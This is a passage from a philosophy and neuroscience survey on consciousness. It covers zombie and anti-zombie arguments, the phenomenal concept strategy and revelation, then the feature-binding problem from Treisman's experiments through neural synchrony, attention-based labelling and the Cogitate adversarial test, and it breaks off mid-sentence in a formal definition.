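Russellian monists can call themselves physicalists, because the inner nature of mass belongs to matter. But Chalmers thinks their view has much in common with dualism, and he expects many physicalists to reject it.

### Whether anyone has conceived of a zombie

Dennett (1995) argues in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that people who think they are conceiving of zombies are imagining something simpler. They suppose, for example, that a zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove but would not be upset by the memory of the burn. That contradicts the definition, because a physical duplicate of someone who dreads stoves will show every sign of dreading them. Two of Dennett's opponents, Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, thought zombies were very unlikely to develop words for mental states. Dennett replied that our duplicates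 were exactly as likely to develop these words as we were.

Dennett calls a zombie with enough internal complexity a "zimbo". A zimbo has states that track its other states and that do everything our beliefs about our own minds do. It therefore thinks, at least in a functional sense, that it is in pain, and it wonders why pain has to hurt. Dennett holds that once we have explained all this, no real difference remains between a zimbo and a conscious person. He compares removing consciousness while leaving every cognitive system intact to removing someone's health while leaving every bodily function intact.

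Dennett is right that people often imagine zombies carelessly, and this should make us less sure of our intuitions about them. But someone can accept everything he says about what zimboes do and still ask whether there is anything it is like to be one. The comparison with health doesn't settle this. Nobody can be unhealthy while every part of the body works properly, because that is what we mean by health. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is also just the proper working of the parts. Dennett has asked his opponents for a reason to believe that zimboes differ from conscious people that does not rest on tradition or intuition. Chalmers answers that each of us knows from our own case that we have experiences, but Dennett would say a zimbo thinks this too.

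Alex Carruth makes a related point with a clock, in a passage quoted in *Can we really imagine zombies?*. You can picture an exact duplicate of a clock and tell yourself that its hands run backwards, but this is not the same as conceiving of such a duplicate. With the clock, though, we can identify the contradiction, because someone who knows how the gears fit together can work out which way the hands must turn. To show that zombies are inconceivable in the same way, one would have to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

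Robert Kirk defended the idea of zombies in the 1970s but later came to believe it was incoherent, and he has tried to show why. This reversal inspired the title of *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (Sepetyi 2021).

1. If a zombie world is conceivable, so is the same world with qualia added. Physical causes already account for everything that happens there, so the qualia have no effects.
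2. If these qualia are the people's experiences, the people must be able to attend to them, compare them and remember them.
3. Attending, comparing and remembering are processes in which one change causes another. Qualia without effects cannot take part, so the brain must do all the work.
4. The brain causes the qualia, and the pattern of its activity matches theirs, but this is not enough to put anyone in touch with them.
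5. So the people must be in touch with their qualia and cannot be, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 is plausible for most things. A woman walking towards the sun casts a shadow behind her that matches her outline, but the match does not make her aware of the shadow. Chalmers replies that experiences are different because we are acquainted with them, meaning that having an experience already puts a person in touch with it, without any signal passing between them. This is somewhat mysterious, and Kirk's argument is a good reason to doubt that our own experiences have no effects. But to show that zombies are inconceivable, Kirk needs to show that being acquainted with an experience that has no effects is a contradiction, which isn't obvious.

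### From conceivable to possible

Type B physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable, so they can set these difficulties aside, but they have to reject Chalmers's principle. If they are right, the link between brain and experience is what he calls a strong necessity. Such a truth holds in every possible world, whether we consider that world as actual or as counterfactual, yet reasoning alone could not establish it. Chalmers looked for other examples and found no clear ones.

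A god who exists in every possible world, but whose existence nobody could prove a priori, would be a counterexample to the claim that whatever is conceivable is possible. The laws of nature might be counterexamples too, if nothing in any possible world could obey different laws. Chalmers rejects both suggestions, but he adds that they would not help physicalists anyway. A god who had to exist would presumably still be nonphysical, and even if a law made it absolutely necessary that C-fibre firing comes with pain, the firing and the pain could still be two things.

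Mathematics poses a harder problem for Chalmers's principle. Mathematicians have shown that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If the hypothesis has a definite answer that even a perfect reasoner could not discover, the principle as he usually states it is false. Chalmers counts this among the most serious challenges, but replies that the hypothesis may have no definite answer, or that a better reasoner might find one. He also points out that we seem able to picture a zombie but cannot picture a situation in which a mathematical truth fails, so a weaker principle limited to what we can coherently imagine would survive.

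Chalmers is too harsh when he complains that physicalists believe in a strong necessity here only because they want to save physicalism. Brown, in *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, describes Block's view that nobody explains why identities hold, and that we accept them because they let us explain other things. Supposing that water is H2O lets us explain why it freezes when it does. Supposing that pain is a brain state lets us explain how pain can make a hand jerk back even though the movement already has sufficient physical causes. That is a reason to accept the identity that does not depend on loyalty to physicalism, but it does not explain why this identity, unlike the others, is so easy to imagine being false.

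### Anti-zombies

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, used the zombie argument's own form of reasoning against it. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of one of us who has all our experiences, in a world that is physically identical to ours and contains nothing nonphysical. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies.

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
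3. If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

If anti-zombies are possible, the physical facts about their world are enough to guarantee their experiences. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be enough here too. Zombies would have those physical facts without the experiences, so zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. If both are conceivable, Chalmers's principle is false.

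People who defend the zombie argument must therefore deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. Chalmers had already answered a similar argument from the claim that physicalism is conceivable. He said that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process, and that even if we cannot rule this out at first, a perfect reasoner might. Frankish replies that the difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were one person than that they were two, but nobody could rule out either a priori.

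Chalmers also argues that if his principle is true and zombies are conceivable, there must be a hidden contradiction in the idea that physicalism is true. Frankish points out that one can argue equally well that if the principle is true and anti-zombies are conceivable, there must be a hidden contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Defenders of zombies could break the tie with a separate argument that consciousness cannot be physical, but they would then no longer need the zombie argument.

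Sepetyi (2019) sides with Chalmers in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*. The argument about structure and function gives a reason to think that no description of the brain could rule out zombies, and anti-zombies may seem to have no similar support. But that argument shows at most that nobody could deduce experience from physics. A type B physicalist agrees, and can still conceive of a world in which pain is a brain state, because on her view this has to be discovered, not deduced. Unless someone finds a contradiction in that, the zombie argument gives no independent reason to reject physicalism.

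The anti-zombie argument does not prove physicalism either. Frankish meant it mainly to neutralise its rival, and he thinks the natural conclusion is that both fail because conceivability does not guarantee possibility. A type A physicalist could instead keep the principle that conceivability guarantees possibility and deny that zombies are conceivable. Richard Brown, who calls his version of anti-zombies "shombies", writes in *The Conceivability of Shombies* that he is willing to grant the principle but still finds the zombie argument inconclusive. None of this closes Levine's gap, because being able to conceive of a world in which C-fibre firing simply is pain does not explain why it hurts.

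## Since 1990: the reply that two concepts pick out one state

Type B physicalists accept that nobody will ever deduce from the firing of C-fibres that someone is in pain, but they can still try to explain why nobody will. Since about 1990, many physicalists have argued that the reason lies in how we think about experience. They say we have phenomenal concepts, which we use to think of an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" would then express two concepts of one state. Daniel Stoljar named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy in 2005.

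Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, say that the important feature of phenomenal concepts is their isolation, meaning that no other concepts have a priori links to them. Someone could learn everything about how a brain works and still think, without contradicting herself, that this feeling might be missing from it. So we should expect to find zombies conceivable even if they are impossible. The isolation would also explain how Mary could learn an old fact in a new way. If the strategy works, it shows only that physicalism could be true despite the gap.

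Foerster (2019), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Mind-Body Problem*, argues that if any arguments establish an epistemic gap, they also support the strategy. For example, a dualist might say that zombies are conceivable because nobody can define pain in physical terms. But that is a fact about the concept of pain, and the physicalist says the gap comes from the concept. The dualist can answer that the concept can't be defined in physical terms because pain isn't physical. So the physicalist needs to describe a mechanism by which a purely physical brain would produce such concepts.

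### Recognising, pointing and quoting

Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. A hiker who keeps coming across an unfamiliar cactus may learn to recognise "one of those" without knowing its name or any botany. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same species, and it would take investigation to discover that the two concepts pick out the same plant. Loar thought we recognise our own brain states in a similar way, but without relying on a further property. The hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks to her, but she recognises pain by the pain itself. Loar meant this to answer Max Black's objection that we must pick out the brain state by some nonphysical property.

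On Loar's account, Mary cannot recognise the experience of red as "one of those" until she has had it. Zombies are conceivable because we can recognise a state without knowing what it is made of or what it does. We therefore cannot infer a priori from a description of a duplicate's brain that the duplicate has "one of those".

John Perry and others compared phenomenal concepts with "I" and "now". A person could know every objective fact about the world's history and still not know what time it is now, but nobody concludes that "now" refers to something nonphysical. If a phenomenal concept means something like "this state", Mary learns on her release that she is in this state, one she had already read about. Perry also used the comparison to explain why pain seems separable from C-fibre firing. On his account, it seems separable because "this state" might have picked out a different brain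 state. Papineau objects in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that when he imagines pain without C-fibre firing, it seems to him that pain is something other than the firing, not that he might have pointed to a different brain state.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, adds that ignorance about "now" disappears from the outside. If you lose track of time at noon, an observer with a complete history of the world knows that at noon you are wondering what time it is, and has nothing else to find out about your situation. But if this observer has never seen red, she may still not know what the tomato looks like to Mary. The objection is strong because Mary seems to learn something that other people could also fail to know, which is not true of her learning that she is in "this" state.

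A third proposal starts from quotation. When we write that "zebra" has five letters, the sentence contains the word it is about. Papineau suggested in a 2002 book that phenomenal concepts have the form "the experience: ___", where an experience, or an imagined version of it, fills the blank. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a similar view. When someone thinks about the pain she is having, the pain is part of her concept, which is why the concept refers to pain. A thought about water, by contrast, doesn't contain any water and only has to be connected with it in the right way.

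Before her release, Mary had no experience of red to fill the blank. The account also predicts that we can conceive of zombies. The concept refers to pain directly, without a description that the physical facts about a zombie could satisfy, so those facts cannot contradict the supposition that the zombie feels nothing.

Papineau revised the comparison with quotation because it implies that a thought about an experience must contain that experience. After her release, Mary can truly think "I am not now having or imagining that experience", which would then be impossible. He now thinks phenomenal concepts are a special use of the concepts we form by perceiving things. Seeing a bird leaves a sensory template in the brain. Later sightings or acts of imagination reactivate the template, and the person attaches information to it. If she attaches the fact that the bird has a missing claw, she is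 using the template to think about that bird. If she attaches the fact that it eats seeds, she is thinking about the species. If she attaches the fact that it goes fuzzy when she is tired and stops when she closes her eyes, she is thinking about her experience of seeing the bird.

Mary can also copy this information into a separate mental file and use it without activating the template, which lets her think about red without seeing or imagining it. She has to see red first only because humans are not born with the template.

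Some philosophers doubt that Mary lacked the concept of experiencing red. A patient who knows little about arthritis can still have the concept of it, because she relies on doctors to know what the word means. Mary might have got her concept from other people in the same way. A physicalist can reply that Mary had the concept but had not mastered it. The physicalist then has to explain why mastery requires seeing red, which is much the same task as before.

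Kammerer, in *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings*, objects that most versions of the strategy make phenomenal concepts unlike any others. The worry is reasonable, since inventing a unique kind of concept to solve a single problem is suspicious. Papineau's revised account does better here because it uses the same templates we need to think about birds.

Papineau also suggests why physicalism is so hard to believe, as he admits it is even for him. Thinking about pain in terms of what it is like involves a pain or a faint copy of one. Thinking about neurons doesn't, so it seems to leave the pain out. But a thought can be about something without containing it, just as we can think about measles without having measles. Nagel had made a similar suggestion in his footnote about how we imagine pains and brain states. This probably explains some of the resistance to physicalism, but it is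 less clear that it explains all of it, because many people who consider the question without feeling or imagining any pain still find it hard to see how pain could be activity in neurons.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. Let C be the claim that people have the special feature a given account relies on, such as concepts that contain experiences.

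1. Either we can conceive of exact physical duplicates of ourselves who lack this feature, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not fully explain why we have it.
3. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have the feature too.
4. These zombies do not share our knowledge of experience.
5. So if we cannot conceive of duplicates without the feature, having it does not explain our knowledge of experience.
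6. So either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our knowledge of experience.

Type B physicalists cannot dismiss this argument by saying that zombies are impossible, because it requires zombies to be merely conceivable, which they accept. The argument also assumes that if an explanation of a fact is complete, it is inconceivable that the explanation could hold without the fact. Most type B physicalists accept this too, since it is why they think there is an explanatory gap.

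To support line 4, Chalmers imagines Zombie Mary leaving her room. She learns to sort red things from green ones and, if zombies can know anything, she may learn that she is in "this" state. But there is nothing it is like for her to see a tomato, so there seems to be nothing else for her to learn. In comparing what Mary and her zombie twin know, Chalmers considers whether their corresponding beliefs are true, how well justified they are, and whether they are substantial or trivial.

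The quotational account illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can put one of its own internal states into a thought, as if between quotation marks. If she replaced that state with a different one that did the same job, we would not expect the system to know the difference, because it would know only that it was in "this" state. Chalmers calls accounts like this thin. They may be physically explicable, but they don't explain what Mary learns. Alternatively, we could assume that the quoted state is an experience, and that quoting it gives the thinker knowledge of what it is like. This thick account explains what Mary learns, but it assumes something the physicalist was supposed to explain.

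Balog replies that whether we can explain a feature depends on how we describe it. We can describe Mary's new concept as containing an experience that feels like something to her. That explains what she learns, but no physical fact explains why she has such a concept. We can also describe it as one brain state inside a larger one, which physics can explain, but this description doesn't explain what she learns. Balog thinks both descriptions are of the same thing. If so, the new gap is just another case of having two concepts of one state, and phenomenal concepts explain it as they explained the old one. Papineau agrees, and says he would give the same explanation for any further gaps Chalmers finds.

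Chalmers objects that this reply is either circular or leads to an endless regress. He argues that phenomenal concepts can't give physicalists a good reason to think that gaps in explanation don't imply gaps in the world, and that physicalists who already have such a reason don't need phenomenal concepts. Balog answers that his reasoning is equally circular, because he assumes that gaps in explanation do imply gaps in the world. She calls this a stalemate, and thinks the only way to break it is to ask whether physicalism or dualism is the simpler and more explanatory theory overall.

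Balog is right that the dilemma doesn't refute physicalism, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. But the strategy was meant to explain in physical terms why we cannot explain experience physically. On Balog's account, it does so only if a concept that contains a felt pain is identical to a certain structure in the brain. Someone who doubts that pain is a brain state has no reason to accept this second identity, so the strategy is unlikely to persuade them.

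### Whether a zombie knows as much as we do

Carruthers and Veillet avoid this problem by describing phenomenal concepts only by what they do, so that zombies have them too. They then deny line 4. If a man lives in a world whose lakes contain XYZ and says that "water" is refreshing, his belief is true, but it is about XYZ. Similarly, a zombie who says "I am conscious" may be saying something true about a state he has that feels like nothing. They argue that zombie Mary learns as much as Mary, but about something else.

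Chalmers replies that when people conceive of zombies, they conceive of beings whose inner lives are much poorer than ours, not equally rich but different. Carruthers and Veillet agree that zombies lack feelings, and that this is a dreadful thing to lack, but deny that they also lack true or justified beliefs. They say that if Chalmers insists that our knowledge differs from zombies' because it includes the presence of experiences, he is demanding that the strategy explain experience itself, when it was only supposed to explain why zombies are conceivable and why there seems to be an explanatory gap.

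This is a good answer if we only want to explain why nobody can deduce facts about experience from physics, since zombies couldn't deduce facts about their corresponding states either. But Chalmers points out that the arguments against physicalism start from our knowledge that we have experiences and that Mary finds out what some of them are like. If a zombie's beliefs are just as true and well justified as ours, it is unclear what justifies our certainty that our own states feel like something.

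Papineau answers that we need not worry about zombies, because an exact duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. He cannot say the same about creatures with silicon chips in place of neurons if consciousness requires neurons. He suspects that these creatures would be conscious, but he accepts that if they weren't, they would still know their own states just as we know ours, and their philosophers could say that we lack something they have. This is consistent but hard to believe, because it means that feeling pain gives us no better grasp of it than a silicon creature has of a state that feels like nothing.

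A physicalist might then wonder whether the silicon creatures really lack anything. Chalmers had noted that physicalists could use phenomenal concepts to explain why people believe in a gap that does not exist, but he thought this would suit type A physicalists better than type B. Sasaki (2025) defends an illusionist answer to the dilemma in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*.

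### Whether experience reveals its own nature

Philip Goff and Martine Nida-Rümelin object to the strategy by arguing that having an experience shows us what that experience is, an idea philosophers call revelation. In *Revelation and Physicalism*, Trogdon discusses an argument that revelation refutes physicalism directly.

1. Thinking about pain by way of what it is like reveals the nature of pain.
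2. If pain were physical or functional by nature, it would therefore seem physical or functional when we thought of it in this way.
3. It does not.
4. So pain is not physical or functional by nature.

Trogdon thinks that this argument fails but that revelation may still undermine the phenomenal concept strategy. People could have the concept of water without knowing that water contains hydrogen, because the concept left open what water is. If the concept of pain does not leave open what pain is, physicalists cannot say in the same way that pain has an undiscovered physical nature.

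Balog replies that the concept reveals the nature of pain in one sense but not in another. Having a pain shows us what pain is like, which is essential to it, but doesn't show us that pain is physical, because it doesn't break pain down into physical parts or functions. The distinction is sensible, but it requires the physicalist to explain how the feel of pain could be the same thing as a pattern of firing neurons.

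In *What New Wave Materialists Can't Say*, Lewtas argues against physicalists who go further and say that physical and phenomenal concepts each represent an experience completely and accurately. He thinks two different representations of the same thing cannot both be complete and accurate. Balog can avoid the objection by denying that the phenomenal concept is complete. She must still explain how both concepts can give us a substantial grasp of the nature of one experience, a challenge discussed in *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Concepts, and the New Challenge to Physicalism*. The paper proposes that a property can be both a power to affect things and a quality. Physics might then describe the power while we feel the quality. This view is close to Russellian monism, so many physicalists may not want it.

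One reason to believe in revelation is that we do not seem to be missing anything about the nature of pain when we feel it. But pain could have a hidden nature that we fail to notice. Another reason is Kripke's point that whatever feels like pain is pain. Papineau can explain this without revelation. If the concept of pain uses pain itself, it will seem to us that the concept could not have referred to anything else, even if we do not know what pain is. These replies weaken the case for revelation, but they don't show that it is false.

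Experiences that turn out to be more complicated than they seemed might be evidence against revelation. For example, someone may hear a chord as a single sound and, after practice, hear three notes in it. If her experience contained three notes all along, having it did not reveal everything about its nature. But a defender of revelation can say that practice changed the experience, or that experience fully reveals only simple qualities, such as the look of red. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between these explanations, since everyone can agree about what she reports before and after.

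A theory of how concepts refer might help more. Papineau thinks that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience because its function is to gather information about that experience. A brain state that felt like nothing could refer to pain equally well if it had the same function. If he is right, referring to pain doesn't require knowing its nature, but then it is puzzling why feeling a pain puts us in such a good position to know about it.

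Dualists have no easy answer to this either. They often say we are acquainted with our experiences, and some take acquaintance to be basic. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, Livingston traces the problem to a dispute between Moritz Schlick, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath about how the presence of an experience can justify a belief about it. He finds it very plausible that acquaintance exists, but thinks neither physicalists nor their opponents have a good account of it.

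## Since 1990: how the brain joins separately processed features

The arguments so far have mostly concerned single qualities, such as the look of red or the hurt of pain. But people see red as the colour of something. Someone looking at a red square beside a green circle sees the square as red and the circle as green, even though the brain seems to register colours and shapes at least partly independently. Feature binding is the process by which the brain represents such features as belonging to one object. It is narrower than phenomenal unity, which also covers cases such as hearing a car while seeing the square. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that a mechanism of binding might also be the basis of consciousness, which brought a problem about vision into the dispute about qualia.

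A simple visual system might have four detectors, which respond to red, green, squares and circles wherever they appear. All four respond to a red square and a green circle shown together, and all four also respond to a green square and a red circle, so their signals alone cannot distinguish the two scenes. The problem arises only when there is more than one object, because a single object must have whatever colour and shape the detectors have picked up.

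One solution is to add a detector for every combination of features. The brain has some of these. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to red vertical lines. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten directions of movement need 40 detectors if each feature has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. People can also see combinations they have never met before, such as a blue zebra, so the brain probably has a more flexible method as well.

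### Evidence that joining features takes work

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the brain registers colours and shapes automatically across the whole scene, but needs focused attention to join them reliably. In one experiment, six people looked at cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed a key to say whether a target was there. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature identified it. In the other it was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts.

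| Target | Extra time per added letter, target present | Extra time per added letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Green T | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |

Adding letters hardly delayed people looking for a blue letter or an S when one was present. The time they took to search for a green T rose steadily with the number of letters, and it rose about twice as fast when there was no green T. We would expect this if people check the letters one at a time, at roughly 60 milliseconds each, and stop when they find the target, which on average happens halfway through. When the card had only one letter, people recognised the green T as quickly as the other targets. The difficulty therefore came from having several objects in view, as we would expect from the example of the four detectors.

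The idea that people check one letter at a time is probably too simple. Pashler (1987) proposed that they move from one clump of items to the next and check everything in a clump at once. Treisman and Gelade's subjects still searched in the same way after as many as 13 blocks of practice, but Peter Tse and his colleagues have since found that training can make search for a combination almost as easy as search for a single feature. They presented this work at *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, a symposium that Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik (2026) organised. The improvement carried over to combinations that people had not practised. So search times do not show that people always need focused attention to join features.

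People's mistakes are more direct evidence. In 1982 Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with coloured letters between them. They asked for the digits first and then the letters, and people sometimes reported a brown T when the display had contained a blue T and a brown R. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, people who glimpse blue As and red Bs report a blue B or a red A more often than they report a colour or letter that was not there. This suggests that they detected the right features but combined them wrongly.

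In 1995, Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman described R.M., a stroke patient with damage around both parietal lobes who made much more serious mistakes of this kind. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, he could read single letters and name single colours, but he could not see two letters of different colours at the same time. He was likely to see a letter in the wrong colour, with its shape in one place and its colour in another. In a later study with moving letters, he often saw one letter with the other's motion, and even when he joined two features correctly, he could get the third wrong.

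*Attention and Feature Integration* describes another patient, with damage to a parietal lobe. When she had to concentrate on digits in the middle of her view, she made far more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the other. These errors became much rarer when she did not have to do the digit task. Two cases are too few to establish exactly what the parietal lobes do, but both fit the idea that joining features depends on attention.

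Treisman and Gelade noticed that their theory seems to conflict with experience. We always see a shape as having some colour, size and place, and we do not see empty space where we are not attending. They suggested that the brain also joins unattended features before we become conscious of them, but that it relies partly on what is likely and otherwise joins them at random. We are therefore unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. If they are right, we cannot tell from an experience alone whether our brain worked out a combination or guessed it.

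### Neurons that fire in step

In the 1980s several researchers suggested that the brain might use timing to show which features belong together. When someone looks at the red square and the green circle, her "red" and "square" neurons might fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, while her "green" and "circle" neurons fire together at 12, 37 and 62. If the colours changed places, "red" would fire in step with "circle". The neurons would fire just as often in both cases, so each could carry two signals. *Synchrony Unbound* (Shadlen and Movshon, 1999) explains that a neuron's firing rate would indicate how effective the stimulus is for that neuron, and its timing would be a "tag" for the group of neurons it belongs to.

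Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and their colleagues found apparent support for this in 1989. They recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Neurons responding to different parts of one long bar of light fired in step more than neurons responding to two separate short bars. Their shared rhythm was in the gamma range, about 30 to 80 cycles a second. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, a review favourable to the idea, reports that neurons up to 7 millimetres apart synchronised their firing to within milliseconds.

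Crick and Koch then proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 cycles a second are the basis of consciousness. They pointed out that these oscillations seemed to accompany awareness in both vision and smell, and might explain binding and help hold information in working memory. In a later experiment on cats, researchers showed each eye a different image, which makes perception alternate between the two. Synchrony was stronger among neurons responding to whichever image was dominant. By 1999 some supporters were making a weaker claim. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) suggests that synchrony may be one of several things awareness requires.

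Even if neurons use synchrony as a label, this would not explain how the brain works out which neurons to label. Something must determine that the red belongs with the square before the neurons representing "red" and "square" can fire in step to mark the connection. A good deal of experimental evidence also goes against synchrony as the label. Roelfsema, who worked with Singer on the hypothesis in the 1990s, now rejects it.

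He points out that gamma synchrony usually disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart. The neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart in the human primary visual cortex, so gamma synchrony could not join them. It is also weak between different visual areas, where it would have to link colour with shape. In one study, neurons in the second visual area fired about 3 milliseconds after those in the first, roughly the time signals take to travel between the two areas. If every further stage added a similar delay, neurons at distant stages would no longer fire in synchrony.

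Roelfsema and two colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by training monkeys to follow a curve mentally from one end to the other while ignoring a second curve. If synchrony joins the parts of an object, neurons responding to the same curve should be more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves. But the synchrony was equally weak in both cases, and one monkey showed none. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?* (2005) similarly reports that grouping made little difference to synchrony between neurons in a brain area that responds to motion.

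Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to make neurons in the visual cortex of mice fire, either in a 3-millisecond burst or spread over 100 milliseconds. The mice detected both equally well when the total number of impulses was the same. Making neurons fire directly with light differs from natural vision, but the result makes it less likely that precise timing matters much to the rest of the brain.

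Despite these findings, brain rhythms may still play some part in binding. At the 2026 symposium, Ana Chica and her colleagues reported that slower alpha and beta rhythms were stronger when people joined colours and shapes correctly than when they made mistakes. They linked this to preparing for the task and ignoring distractions. The rhythms might therefore help people to bind features without being the code that marks which features go together.

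### Labelling one object with extra activity

Roelfsema thinks the brain labels the features of an object by making the neurons that respond to them fire faster. When the person attends to the red square, her "red" and "square" neurons become more active than her "green" and "circle" neurons. When she attends to the circle, the extra activity moves to the "green" and "circle" neurons. In psychological terms, this extra activity is attention to an object, so the proposal offers a mechanism for Treisman's idea.

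The experiment with curves supports him. Neurons in the primary visual cortex that responded to the curve the monkey was following fired more than those that responded to the other curve. The extra activity spread along the curve, reaching neurons at the start after about 113 milliseconds and neurons near the end after about 240. People also take longer to trace longer curves, and they trace several curves one at a time.

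Lisa Kirchberger and her colleagues showed that mice need this later activity for some tasks. The mice had to spot either a striped patch on a plain grey background or a figure that differed from its background only in texture. When the researchers silenced the primary visual cortex as soon as the image appeared, the mice had trouble with both. When the researchers silenced it just after its first response, the mice could still find the stripes but not the textured figure.

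A neuron might also fire faster just because an object stands out from its background. Roelfsema replies that attention strongly affects some neurons and hardly affects others, so later areas can compare the two groups to tell whether an object is attended or merely conspicuous. This seems workable, and researchers have extracted the two signals separately from recordings. The evidence is strongest for grouping the parts of a shape or separating a figure from its background. Roelfsema has less direct evidence about how the brain joins a colour to a shape, though attending to an object does raise activity in many areas at once.

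His account implies that the brain can flexibly bind only one object at a time, but we seem to see the red square and the green circle together. He allows that neurons already tuned to particular combinations of features can represent other objects at the same time. Treisman and Gelade's suggestion that the brain guesses about unattended objects could also help explain why the rest of the scene does not look like a jumble of unconnected colours and shapes.

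### The Cogitate test

Synchrony still plays a part in some theories of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of two such theories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly in the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the neural version of Baars's theory, contents become conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex amplifies and broadcasts them. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

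The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They had to watch for a few particular targets. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants with functional MRI and magnetic fields in another 102 with magnetoencephalography. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

Integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised in the gamma range with areas specialised for faces or objects for as long as a person saw the image. Recordings from inside the skull instead showed only synchrony that lasted less than 0.75 seconds, at 2 to 25 cycles a second. Most of it was part of the response to the image appearing.

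Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex. The measure the researchers had chosen in advance did not show this either. Another measure, which tracks whether activity in two areas rises and falls together, showed a connection at the predicted time. The theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed this pattern.

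*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor sensitivity cannot explain the missing burst, because electrodes elsewhere detected responses when images vanished, and prefrontal electrodes detected responses when images appeared. The case against sustained synchrony is weaker. On the chosen measure, the recordings from inside the skull were only 1.15 to 4.9 times as likely without the predicted synchrony as with it. Few electrodes were in the right places, and for the other measure, only four patients contributed data on the connection between early visual areas and face areas. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a plan to test similar predictions in monkeys and mice, collecting data until the evidence for or against synchrony is at least ten to one.

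The Cogitate study also provides little evidence about whether synchrony binds features, because it showed people one object at a time, so there was no second object whose colour or shape they could have joined to the first. Its results do make it less likely that seeing something requires sustained gamma synchrony in the back of the cortex. Supporters of integrated information theory could still change their view of where and how the brain integrates information without giving up the theory's mathematical core.

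### Whether there is a binding problem

In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that binding looks like a problem only because scientists wrongly pictured the visual cortex as a set of separate modules, such as one for colour and another for motion. If the brain never separates these features, it doesn't need to rejoin them.

They cite studies in which neurons and brain areas respond to several features at once. They also re-examine famous patients. L.M., whom textbooks describe as unable to see motion, also had trouble with some shapes and with copying complex figures. M.S., the standard example of colour blindness caused by brain damage, also had trouble recognising objects and faces. In their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, they tested eight features, including colour, shape and motion, and found no consistent link between trouble perceiving one of these and damage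 to a particular area. They did find the well-known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in a person's view, so their methods could detect at least some effects of this kind.

Scholte and de Haan think illusory conjunctions come from showing people arbitrary combinations for a fraction of a second. In nature, colours and textures go together in predictable ways, as in fruit and leaves, and the brain can learn these patterns. They add that artificial neural networks recognise objects without a separate step that binds features.

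This is good evidence against strict modules, but the binding problem does not depend on them. The four detectors would give the same response to both scenes even if they were all in one place. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported at the 2026 symposium that they could read both colour and form from brain scans of almost every area along the pathway that recognises objects, but those areas tended to represent the two features independently rather than as particular combinations. Natural patterns also do not solve the problem when each of two objects could have either colour. For example, knowing what cars usually look like does not tell someone which of the two cars in front of her is red.

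Roelfsema and Thomas Serre replied to Scholte and de Haan in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025). Roelfsema had already argued in his 2023 review that artificial networks have binding problems too. When asked for a picture that included a blue zebra and a red giraffe, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 sometimes produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information about binding a network contains. They call a list of the features present in a scene its feature code, *F*, and a list of the objects present its object code, *O*. The red square and green circle have the same feature code as the green square and red circle, but a different object code. If *Z* is the network's internal representation of the scene, the binding information it contains beyond the features is

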